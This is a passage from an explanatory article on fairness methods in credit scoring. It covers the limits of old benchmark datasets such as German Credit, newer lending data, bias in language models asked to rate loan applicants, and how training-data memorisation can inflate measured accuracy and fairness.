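Grid search, adversarial debiasing and learning fair representations (which re-encodes the data to hide each person's group) tended to rank well, but none was consistently the best. Adversarial debiasing often improved fairness but sharply reduced performance, and learning fair representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

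The study also tried to predict each method's performance from the dataset's properties. How accurately the other columns predict the protected attribute was important for all seven methods. The difference in base rates was important for some methods and negligible for others. A bank therefore can't choose a method by its average rank in published comparisons and has to test several on its own data.

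### A fair scorecard that people can read

Lenders like logistic regression because they can explain a score by pointing to the weight of each column. A neural network may predict better but offers no such explanation. FINDR, the model by Medina-Olivares and colleagues, adds the two together:

z = (weighted sum of the columns) + (neural network's correction)

The model excludes from the network's correction anything that a weighted sum could express. Otherwise, training could move part of a column's effect from its visible weight into the network, and the weights would mean little. The fairness penalty applies to the final score.

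The paper tests FINDR on eight credit datasets, splitting people into two groups at age 25 and aiming for separation as the fairness criterion.

| | South German Credit | Taiwanese card holders |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, area under the ROC curve | 0.818 | 0.722 |
| FINDR, no penalty | 0.823 | 0.774 |
| FINDR, small penalty (λ = 0.1) | 0.824 | 0.774 |
| Share of variation in z from the readable part, no penalty | 96% | 53% |
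| Decisions that differ without the network, no penalty | 3.0% | 8.4% |

On South German Credit, a loan officer could explain nearly every decision from the readable weights, but the network adds little because ordinary logistic regression predicts almost as well. On the Taiwanese data, the network improves the ranking a lot, but the weights explain its decisions less well. For one column, a change that should have raised the predicted risk, according to the column's weight, lowered it for nearly half of the clients.

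A small penalty didn't harm the ranking on either dataset, but closing the gap completely could harm it considerably. With λ = 1, the area under the curve fell to 0.665 on the Taiwanese data. On a file of 233,154 vehicle loans it fell from 0.641 to 0.513, close to random. South German Credit kept a fairly stable ranking even under strong penalties, although its scores became less accurate. Its test set had only 200 people, of whom about 16 would have been young borrowers who defaulted, too few to measure precisely how much fairer the model became.

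### Choosing among classifiers that already exist

A bank that already has several classifiers could also look for the one that best combines accuracy and fairness, instead of building another. The procedure that Kher and colleagues tested does this as the bank handles cases. For each classifier, it keeps a range of plausible values for accuracy and for the acceptance rate in each group. When a new case arrives, the procedure draws a random value from each range and uses the classifier that scores best on the bank's chosen balance of accuracy and fairness. It then uses the result to narrow the ranges. The procedure still occasionally tries classifiers whose performance is uncertain, and it soon stops using poor ones.

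The 18 candidates included ordinary models, models trained with a fairness penalty and some deliberately biased ones. Over 50,000 Bank Marketing cases, taking turns among them was 3.5 percentage points less accurate than always using the most accurate candidate, while the procedure was 0.5 points less accurate than that candidate. When the goal was equal selection rates for married and unmarried clients, the average gap was 5.6 points larger than the fairest candidate's with turn-taking and 1.0 point larger with the procedure. On the Taiwanese data, these differences were 5.0 and 0.2 points.

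In these experiments, the true outcome of every case is known, including those the classifier would reject, but a lender would need some form of reject inference to compare the classifiers' accuracy. The procedure also needs many cases, and simpler alternatives sometimes did better with 10,000 or fewer.

### Equality that makes both groups worse off

A gap can close because the disadvantaged group does better or because the other group does worse. In the lottery above, an additional 16 reliable young borrowers got loans, and 82 reliable older borrowers lost theirs.

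Young applicants may not have gained either. If a loan is worth 1 point to a borrower who repays it and −2 to one who defaults, as in an earlier example, the average for young applicants falls from 0.18 to 0.01, because 24 of the 40 who won the lottery default. The average for older applicants falls from 0.33 to 0.28. The bank achieves perfect separation, but it earns less money and both groups are worse off on average.

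Measuring benefit instead of error rates doesn't solve the problem if the aim is still to close the gap between groups. Wilms and Heitz simulated two groups for whom a positive decision was worth 1 point to people with the good outcome and −1 to everyone else. When the bank wanted the gap between the two groups below 0.18, the most profitable rule was to accept the less promising members of the better-off group and refuse the most promising ones, which closed the gap by reducing that group's benefit.

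One reply is to change the goal. The framework by Wilms and Heitz also lets a lender maximise the average benefit of the worst-off group, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. The lottery fails by that standard because it lowers the average benefit of the group that was already worse off. Another reply is that somebody has to lose when a bank has a fixed number of loans or calls to give out. Moving a call from one client to another isn't pointless levelling down if the second client benefits.

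### Loans that borrowers can't repay

If a bank lowers its approval threshold for a disadvantaged group, the extra borrowers will have a lower predicted chance of repaying than the group members it would have approved anyway. Defaulting can harm an applicant more than being refused, so the remedy may hurt the people it is meant to help.

A sensible response is to set a floor on the chance of repayment. With the values above, a loan benefits the average borrower only if that chance, p, is above two thirds, since p − 2 × (1 − p) is then positive. A bank with a threshold of 80% could lower it to 67% for young applicants, but no lower. This would close only part of the gap, but the bank wouldn't make loans that it expects to do harm. The lottery goes well below this floor, because it lends to people with a 40% chance of repaying.

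The floor depends on accurate scores, and a bank knows least about the people it has usually refused. If it has underestimated how likely they are to repay, some loans below the floor would have been good for the borrower. Trial loans to a few refused applicants would help the bank find out whether it has.

### Gaps in groups nobody constrained

A method that equalises outcomes by age and by marital status separately may still leave them unequal across groups defined by both. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of applicants in these four groups.

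| Acceptance rate | Unmarried | Married | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or under | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Over 25 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Comparing applicants by age alone and by marital status alone can show no disparity even when a young unmarried applicant is half as likely to get a loan as a young married one. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that their penalties have this limitation when applied to each attribute separately.

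The obvious remedy is to constrain the combinations as well, but few of the older methods allow it. Of the 22 that Kozodoi and colleagues catalogued, only two could pursue separation for several attributes at once. Extra constraints can also reduce accuracy. On the Adult data, Kingsman required gaps of at most one percentage point by both sex and race. Equalising selection rates alone reduced accuracy from 83.2% to 81.4%, but equalising true positive rates as well reduced it to 69.7%.

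Another method, GerryFair, searches for badly treated subgroups instead of relying on the analyst to list them. It alternates between training a classifier and finding the subgroup with the largest gap. Moldovan found it difficult to tune and reports that it tended to overfit German Credit, meaning that it learned chance patterns in that dataset. This is unsurprising, since there are only 190 young borrowers to divide into smaller subgroups.

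### Knowing who belongs to which group

Separate thresholds require the bank to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision. Many banks don't have that information, and the law may forbid them to use it. Reweighing and fairness penalties need the protected attribute only during training. Han and colleagues give this as one reason for focusing on training-time methods.

This solves the practical problem better than the moral one. A model that learns separate thresholds through proxies can make nearly the same decisions as one with openly separate thresholds, so Wilms and Heitz ask whether the law should treat them differently.

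Working through proxies also helps people outside the intended group. A model without access to age might favour applicants with a new job and no savings, because many of them are young. A 50-year-old who has just changed jobs would benefit, while a 22-year-old with three years at the same employer would not. The bank takes on extra risk for everyone the model favours, but only some of them belong to the group it wanted to help. Open thresholds are more precise and easier for an outsider to check. Where a bank may lawfully use them, the main argument for a hidden version is that customers might object to the open one.

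## Whether results on these datasets carry over to real banks

Moldovan found that reweighing nearly halved the gap in acceptance rates between young and older borrowers in German Credit. A bank that expects a similar result with its own applicants is relying on four premises:

1. Its applicants resemble the borrowers in the dataset.
2. It records similar facts about them.
3. The outcome it predicts means the same thing.
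4. It makes the same kind of decision.

### Testing the four premises

The borrowers in German Credit took out their loans in southern Germany half a century ago. Results on their data can still apply to a bank today if its applicants resemble them in the ways that affect the method. In the FairGround experiments, Simson and colleagues found that the methods' effects depended on how well the other columns predict the protected attribute and, for some methods, on the difference in base rates between groups. These properties vary even among the public datasets. For example, men default more often than women in the Taiwanese data, but the two rates are almost equal in the University of Hamburg's figures for German Credit. A bank should measure both properties on its own customers before trusting a published result.

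The second premise is weaker. A lender in 1974 may have learned something about a household from a landline in the borrower's own name, but would learn little from one today. Modern lenders can draw on credit bureau records and account transactions, which give a classifier many more ways to infer a person's age or sex. A method that hides age in a dataset with 20 columns may therefore fail in one with several hundred.

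A fixed set of columns can also miss what matters about a particular person. *Representation Fidelity* (Elstner and Potthast, 2026) gives the example of someone who has just changed jobs. Time in the current job may predict repayment for most people but be a poor reason to refuse this applicant. The paper proposes comparing the bank's record with the applicant's own written description and counting the details that appear only in the description.

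Researchers had no letters from the real borrowers in German Credit, so they used six language models (programs that generate text) to write 30,000 loan application letters from the dataset's 1,000 rows. Two annotators examined 47 of the letters and assigned an average of about 24 labels per letter to details that the original row lacked or gave less precisely.

That count doesn't show what the bank's form left out, because the models were instructed to invent plausible details. One letter gives a 21-year-old borrower a job that began in December 2024 and a monthly salary of 2,290 DM, more than twenty years after Germany gave up the Deutsche Mark. The comparison could still be useful to a bank that collected letters from real applicants.

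The third premise fails if the bank defines a bad loan differently. German Credit records whether the borrower kept to the contract, while another lender might count only loans that are never repaid as bad. Suppose 20 of 100 young borrowers pay late and 5 of those 20 never repay, while 15 of 100 older borrowers pay late and 10 of those 15 never repay. Young borrowers are riskier by the first definition and safer by the second, so a method designed to help the riskier group would help a different group at each lender. Each lender's recorded outcomes also depend on which applicants it accepted.

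The fourth premise fails because lenders set interest rates and credit limits as well as accepting or refusing people. German Credit has no column for the interest rate. If a bank lends to 80% of each group but charges one group 6% and the other 9%, a comparison of acceptance rates would find no difference, even though the second group pays about €300 more in the first year on a €10,000 loan.

A dataset also cannot show how lenders and borrowers would react to a fairness rule. Fang and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a rule requiring equal results can weaken firms' incentive to invest in accurate models, which can leave even the protected group worse off. They also cite a model in which lending policies change who applies later, so a fixed rule has unintended long-term effects.

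Mathematical results carry over to real banks more easily than measurements do. The conflict between separation and sufficiency affects any lender whose predictions are imperfect and whose groups have different base rates. But how much profit a bank loses by adopting a particular method depends on all four premises.

### What studies of real lending found

A 2022 study of US mortgages by Fuster and co-authors shows why the type of decision matters. They trained traditional and machine-learning models to predict default, then used the predictions in an economic model of a market where lenders set interest rates. According to a summary by Fang and colleagues, machine learning predicted default better and expanded credit overall, but could also widen interest-rate gaps between racial groups.

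Better predictions can have this effect even if the lender never uses race. Suppose an old model predicts a 10% risk of default for everyone, although the true risk is 8% in one group and 12% in the other. A more accurate model will tend to lower the first group's interest rates and raise the second's. The study's interest rates came from its economic model, not from lenders that had switched to machine learning, so its results are estimates of what would happen if lenders switched.

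In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson found that US credit scores predict default less accurately for historically disadvantaged groups, mainly because those groups' credit files contain less useful information. In their model of the mortgage market, making the scores equally precise across groups would remove about half of the gap in approval rates.

A thin credit file can lead a bank to refuse someone a loan. Suppose that in each of two groups, half of the applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 60% chance, and the bank requires 80%. In the group with full files, the bank can tell the two types apart and accepts half of the applicants. In the group with thin files, it can identify an applicant's type correctly only 60% of the time. Applicants who look safe then have a 78% chance of repaying (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60), so the bank refuses everyone in that group, even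 though its scores are calibrated and the base rate is 75% in both groups.

If a bank lacks information about an applicant, a fairness penalty can't supply it. The bank would do better to look for other evidence, such as rent payments. Researchers are unlikely to discover this problem in German Credit, which has no missing values in its 20 columns.

Studies of larger loan datasets can also report costs in terms that lenders use. Fang and colleagues tested two versions of a penalty on the difference in effort between refused men and women. The version that treats each change separately left expected losses about the same. The one that allows for knock-on effects reduced the difference by more than 90% but increased losses. Both lowered the bank's return on the capital it holds against risk, though the return stayed positive.

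### Should researchers retire the old datasets?

One defence of the old banking datasets is that they let researchers compare methods. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of scanned documents, makes the same argument for that collection. Nearly a third of the labels in one of its categories are wrong, but the audit still recommends keeping the collection because it is effectively the only standard test of its size, and without it papers would have no results in common. The audit also advises researchers to use a corrected version and report results on other data.

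This argument is weaker for German Credit, which has many alternatives. Fabris and colleagues documented more than 200 datasets to help researchers find alternatives. They question whether Adult, COMPAS and German Credit are suitable as general tests of fairness, citing their age, contrived prediction tasks, noisy data and severe coding mistakes.

With 300 test borrowers, the margin of error for a gap in true positive rates between groups is about 15 percentage points, so German Credit also can't reliably rank two methods whose real gaps differ by 5 points. If hundreds of researchers test methods on the same 1,000 loans and keep the ones that do best, some of those methods will have done well by chance.

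German Credit is better suited to teaching. Students can train a model in seconds and check every rate by hand, and the history of the reversed labels is a good lesson in reading documentation. Teachers should use the corrected version, South German Credit. Researchers who make claims about lending should also test them on larger, more recent data.

### Newer public data

Four larger sources are worth considering. The US mortgage disclosure records contain applications that lenders must report under federal law. Home Credit and Give Me Some Credit come from public prediction contests. The Bank Account Fraud suite consists of synthetic applications to open a bank account, generated from a real bank's records.

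| | Rows | Outcome | Protected attributes | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mortgage disclosure records | Millions a year | Lender's decision | Race, ethnicity, sex, age | No repayment outcome; public files omit credit scores |
| Home Credit | 307,511 | Difficulty repaying | Sex, age, family status | Contest rules restrict its use |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | Serious late payment | Age | Only ten columns besides the outcome |
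| Bank Account Fraud | Six files of 1 million | Fraudulent application | Age, employment status, income | Synthetic people; fraud isn't the same as default |

Which dataset to use depends on the question. The mortgage records can show whether lenders refuse similar applicants of different races at different rates, although without credit scores it is hard to tell which applicants are similar. The Home Credit data is better for studying repayment, but only among people who got loans.

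Newer datasets can have serious faults too. *PaMIR* (2026), a collection of public credit-default data, admitted 19 datasets and rejected seven. In two of the rejected datasets, one column reveals the outcome. In a third, a rule generated the outcomes, so a model trained on it would learn the rule instead of how borrowers behave. In a fourth, somebody had shuffled each column separately, which could put one person's income next to another's debts and destroyed any connection between the columns and default. *PaMIR* rejected the other three, including Home Credit, because licences or contest rules forbid their use in the collection.

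Automatic checks for such faults run whenever the collection's files change. Tests also recreate each fault to see whether the checks catch it, because a check that never finds anything may be broken.

Other curators have kept the old banking datasets. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier comparisons of prediction methods and kept 51, including German Credit, Bank Marketing and the Taiwanese card data but not Adult or COMPAS. For small datasets such as German Credit, it divides the data into three parts, tests on each part in turn, and repeats this ten times with different divisions.

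TabArena's inclusion of Bank Marketing is questionable. TabArena is meant to exclude any dataset that needs a split by time, and it dropped 68 otherwise eligible datasets that needed a split by time or group. Yet Vovk and colleagues found that models trained on the early calls in Bank Marketing did badly on the later ones.

TabArena's version of Bank Marketing also has 13 columns besides the outcome, compared with 16 in the UCI repository, so results on the two versions aren't directly comparable. Erickson and colleagues found this problem throughout earlier research, where datasets with the same name had different columns and sometimes different outcome variables. TabArena ranks models by how well they predict, so a dataset's inclusion among its 51 doesn't mean it is suitable for comparing groups. Its version of German Credit still doesn't show which applicants are women.

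### Language models as credit scorers

A bank could also ask a general-purpose language model to assess an applicant. The bank would turn the applicant's data into text, such as "age is 32, loan duration is 48 months", and ask the model whether to approve the loan.

*Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) tested ten language models on loan data from Germany, Ghana and the United States. Given the data in a standard format and no examples, none of the models did better than a simple logistic regression. Many approved or refused nearly everyone, which makes a small gap between groups meaningless. Showing the models up to eight past cases improved their predictions but sometimes widened the gaps.

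On German Credit, a model that its developers had trained on financial tasks showed the largest gaps between men and women of any model, at 13 percentage points in approval rates and 16 in true positive rates. These gaps are poor evidence of bias because random guessing, which ignores sex, produced gaps of 15 and 38 points. Even with only 200 test borrowers, random guessing should seldom produce a gap in true positive rates above about 18 points, so the study's calculation may contain an error. The study also relied on the column that mixes women with single men to identify sex.

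German Credit's wrong code table harms language models more than ordinary classifiers because language models read the labels. The 1994 release labels the people with the healthiest accounts "no checking account", so a language model that treats a missing account as a warning sign will underrate some of the safest borrowers. Azime and colleagues used the default values from that release, which may partly explain why the models did badly on the German loans.

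Experiments with invented applicants avoid these labelling errors. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 18 models to rate applications for a $10,000 loan from 0 to 100. The applicants all had the same income, savings, debts and credit score, and differed only in sex, race, age, citizenship and education. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times.

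| Comparison | Average difference in rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | +0.53 | 0.26 to 0.81 |
| Black compared with White applicants | +0.94 | 0.31 to 1.58 |
| Degree compared with no degree | +1.54 | 0.66 to 2.42 |
| Old compared with young | −0.41 | −0.71 to −0.10 |
| Non-Western compared with Western citizens | −0.61 | −1.27 to 0.06 |

Fourteen of the 18 models gave Black applicants higher average ratings than White applicants, but Claude Sonnet 5 gave Black applicants lower ratings.

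The differences in average ratings are small, ranging from 75.9 for White men without degrees to 78.8 for Black women with degrees, and their effect would depend on the bank's approval threshold. A bank that approved anyone above 60 would probably accept both groups, but one with a threshold of 77 could accept only the second. The experiment used only one set of finances, so it can't show how often the differences would change decisions for a bank's real applicants.

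*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found no significant racial gap in approvals by another model, Gemma-3-12B-IT. This finding is compatible with Chupilkin's because the study tested only one model and suggested race through typically Black or White names, whereas Chupilkin stated race outright and averaged over 18 models whose results often disagreed.

Both experiments test for disparate treatment by changing a person's apparent group and keeping the finances the same. They can't test separation or calibration because invented applicants never repay or default. A higher rating for a degree isn't necessarily unfair, since education may help predict future income even after accounting for current income. The differences by race and sex are harder to defend, because a lender generally isn't allowed to use those attributes in scoring even if they predict repayment.

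Training a language model on tables doesn't necessarily make it a good classifier. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, re-examined Tabula-8B, whose training data included about 4 million tables. On 64 tasks with two possible outcomes, its median accuracy was only 2.5 percentage points better than always predicting the more common outcome. On a dataset of bank loans, it was right 87.7% of the time, while always predicting the more common outcome would have been right 91.9%.

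### When a model has already seen the test

Language models learn from internet text, and copies of the public banking datasets are easy to find online. If German Credit was in a model's training data, the model might recall whether a borrower repaid instead of predicting it. Its accuracy on the dataset would then be a poor guide to its accuracy on new applicants.

The model could also look fairer than it is. A model that remembered every outcome would satisfy separation and sufficiency perfectly. Partial memory has a milder version of the same effect. Suppose a model would normally accept 70% of reliable young borrowers and 85% of reliable older ones, but remembers 40% of each group. Its measured true positive rates would be

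0.4 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 82% for the young

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 91% for older borrowers

The test would find a gap of 9 percentage points, while new applicants would face a gap of 15.

*Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and Caruana, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised public datasets by giving them the first few rows of several datasets and asking for the next ones. Both models reproduced the opening rows of all seven datasets that were freely available online. For four of the seven, GPT-4 also completed rows from random places in the file. It couldn't do this for Adult, so a model can memorise the beginning of a file without memorising the rest.

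Exposure to a dataset in training can matter even when a language model can't recite its rows. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) therefore tested models with multiple-choice questions. Some questions hid a fifth of a row's columns and offered five options for the missing values. Others showed five complete rows and asked which one was real. They found signs of exposure for four of eight public datasets, including the Taiwanese card data, on which five of the six models with reported results did significantly better than chance.

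This is weaker evidence than a model reproducing the rows. A client's card bills are often similar from one month to the next, so a model could sometimes guess a hidden bill from the others without having been trained on the file. Silvestri and colleagues deliberately set a low standard, counting anything better than random guessing as contamination, and they didn't measure how much contamination raised the models' scores. A negative result doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated, since the questions may miss some of the data it has memorized.

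Neither study tested German Credit or Bank Marketing. But German Credit has been freely available since 1994 and is included in several popular software packages, so a researcher should assume that a large language model was trained on it unless the training records show otherwise. Changing the data can make it harder for a model to recall. Gorla and Puduppully cite tests in which altering familiar datasets reduced the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by 6 percentage points. But renaming the columns also removes the meaning that a language model needs to assess an unfamiliar applicant, so it isn't a complete solution.

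Among the tabular foundation models described in the section on calibration, TabPFN and TabICL were pretrained on synthetic tables, while TabDPT was pretrained on real ones (Tanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025). A model trained only on synthetic tables can't have memorised German Credit's borrowers. But its developers may still have chosen the design that scored best on public datasets, so good results on those datasets can overstate how well the model would do on other data.

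A lender can avoid the problem by testing on its own recent applications, if it has never published them or given them to the model's developer. Bordt and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a medical dataset that had never been online and found no sign that the models had learned its contents. Researchers can't avoid the problem with German Credit, because all 1,000 rows are already public.
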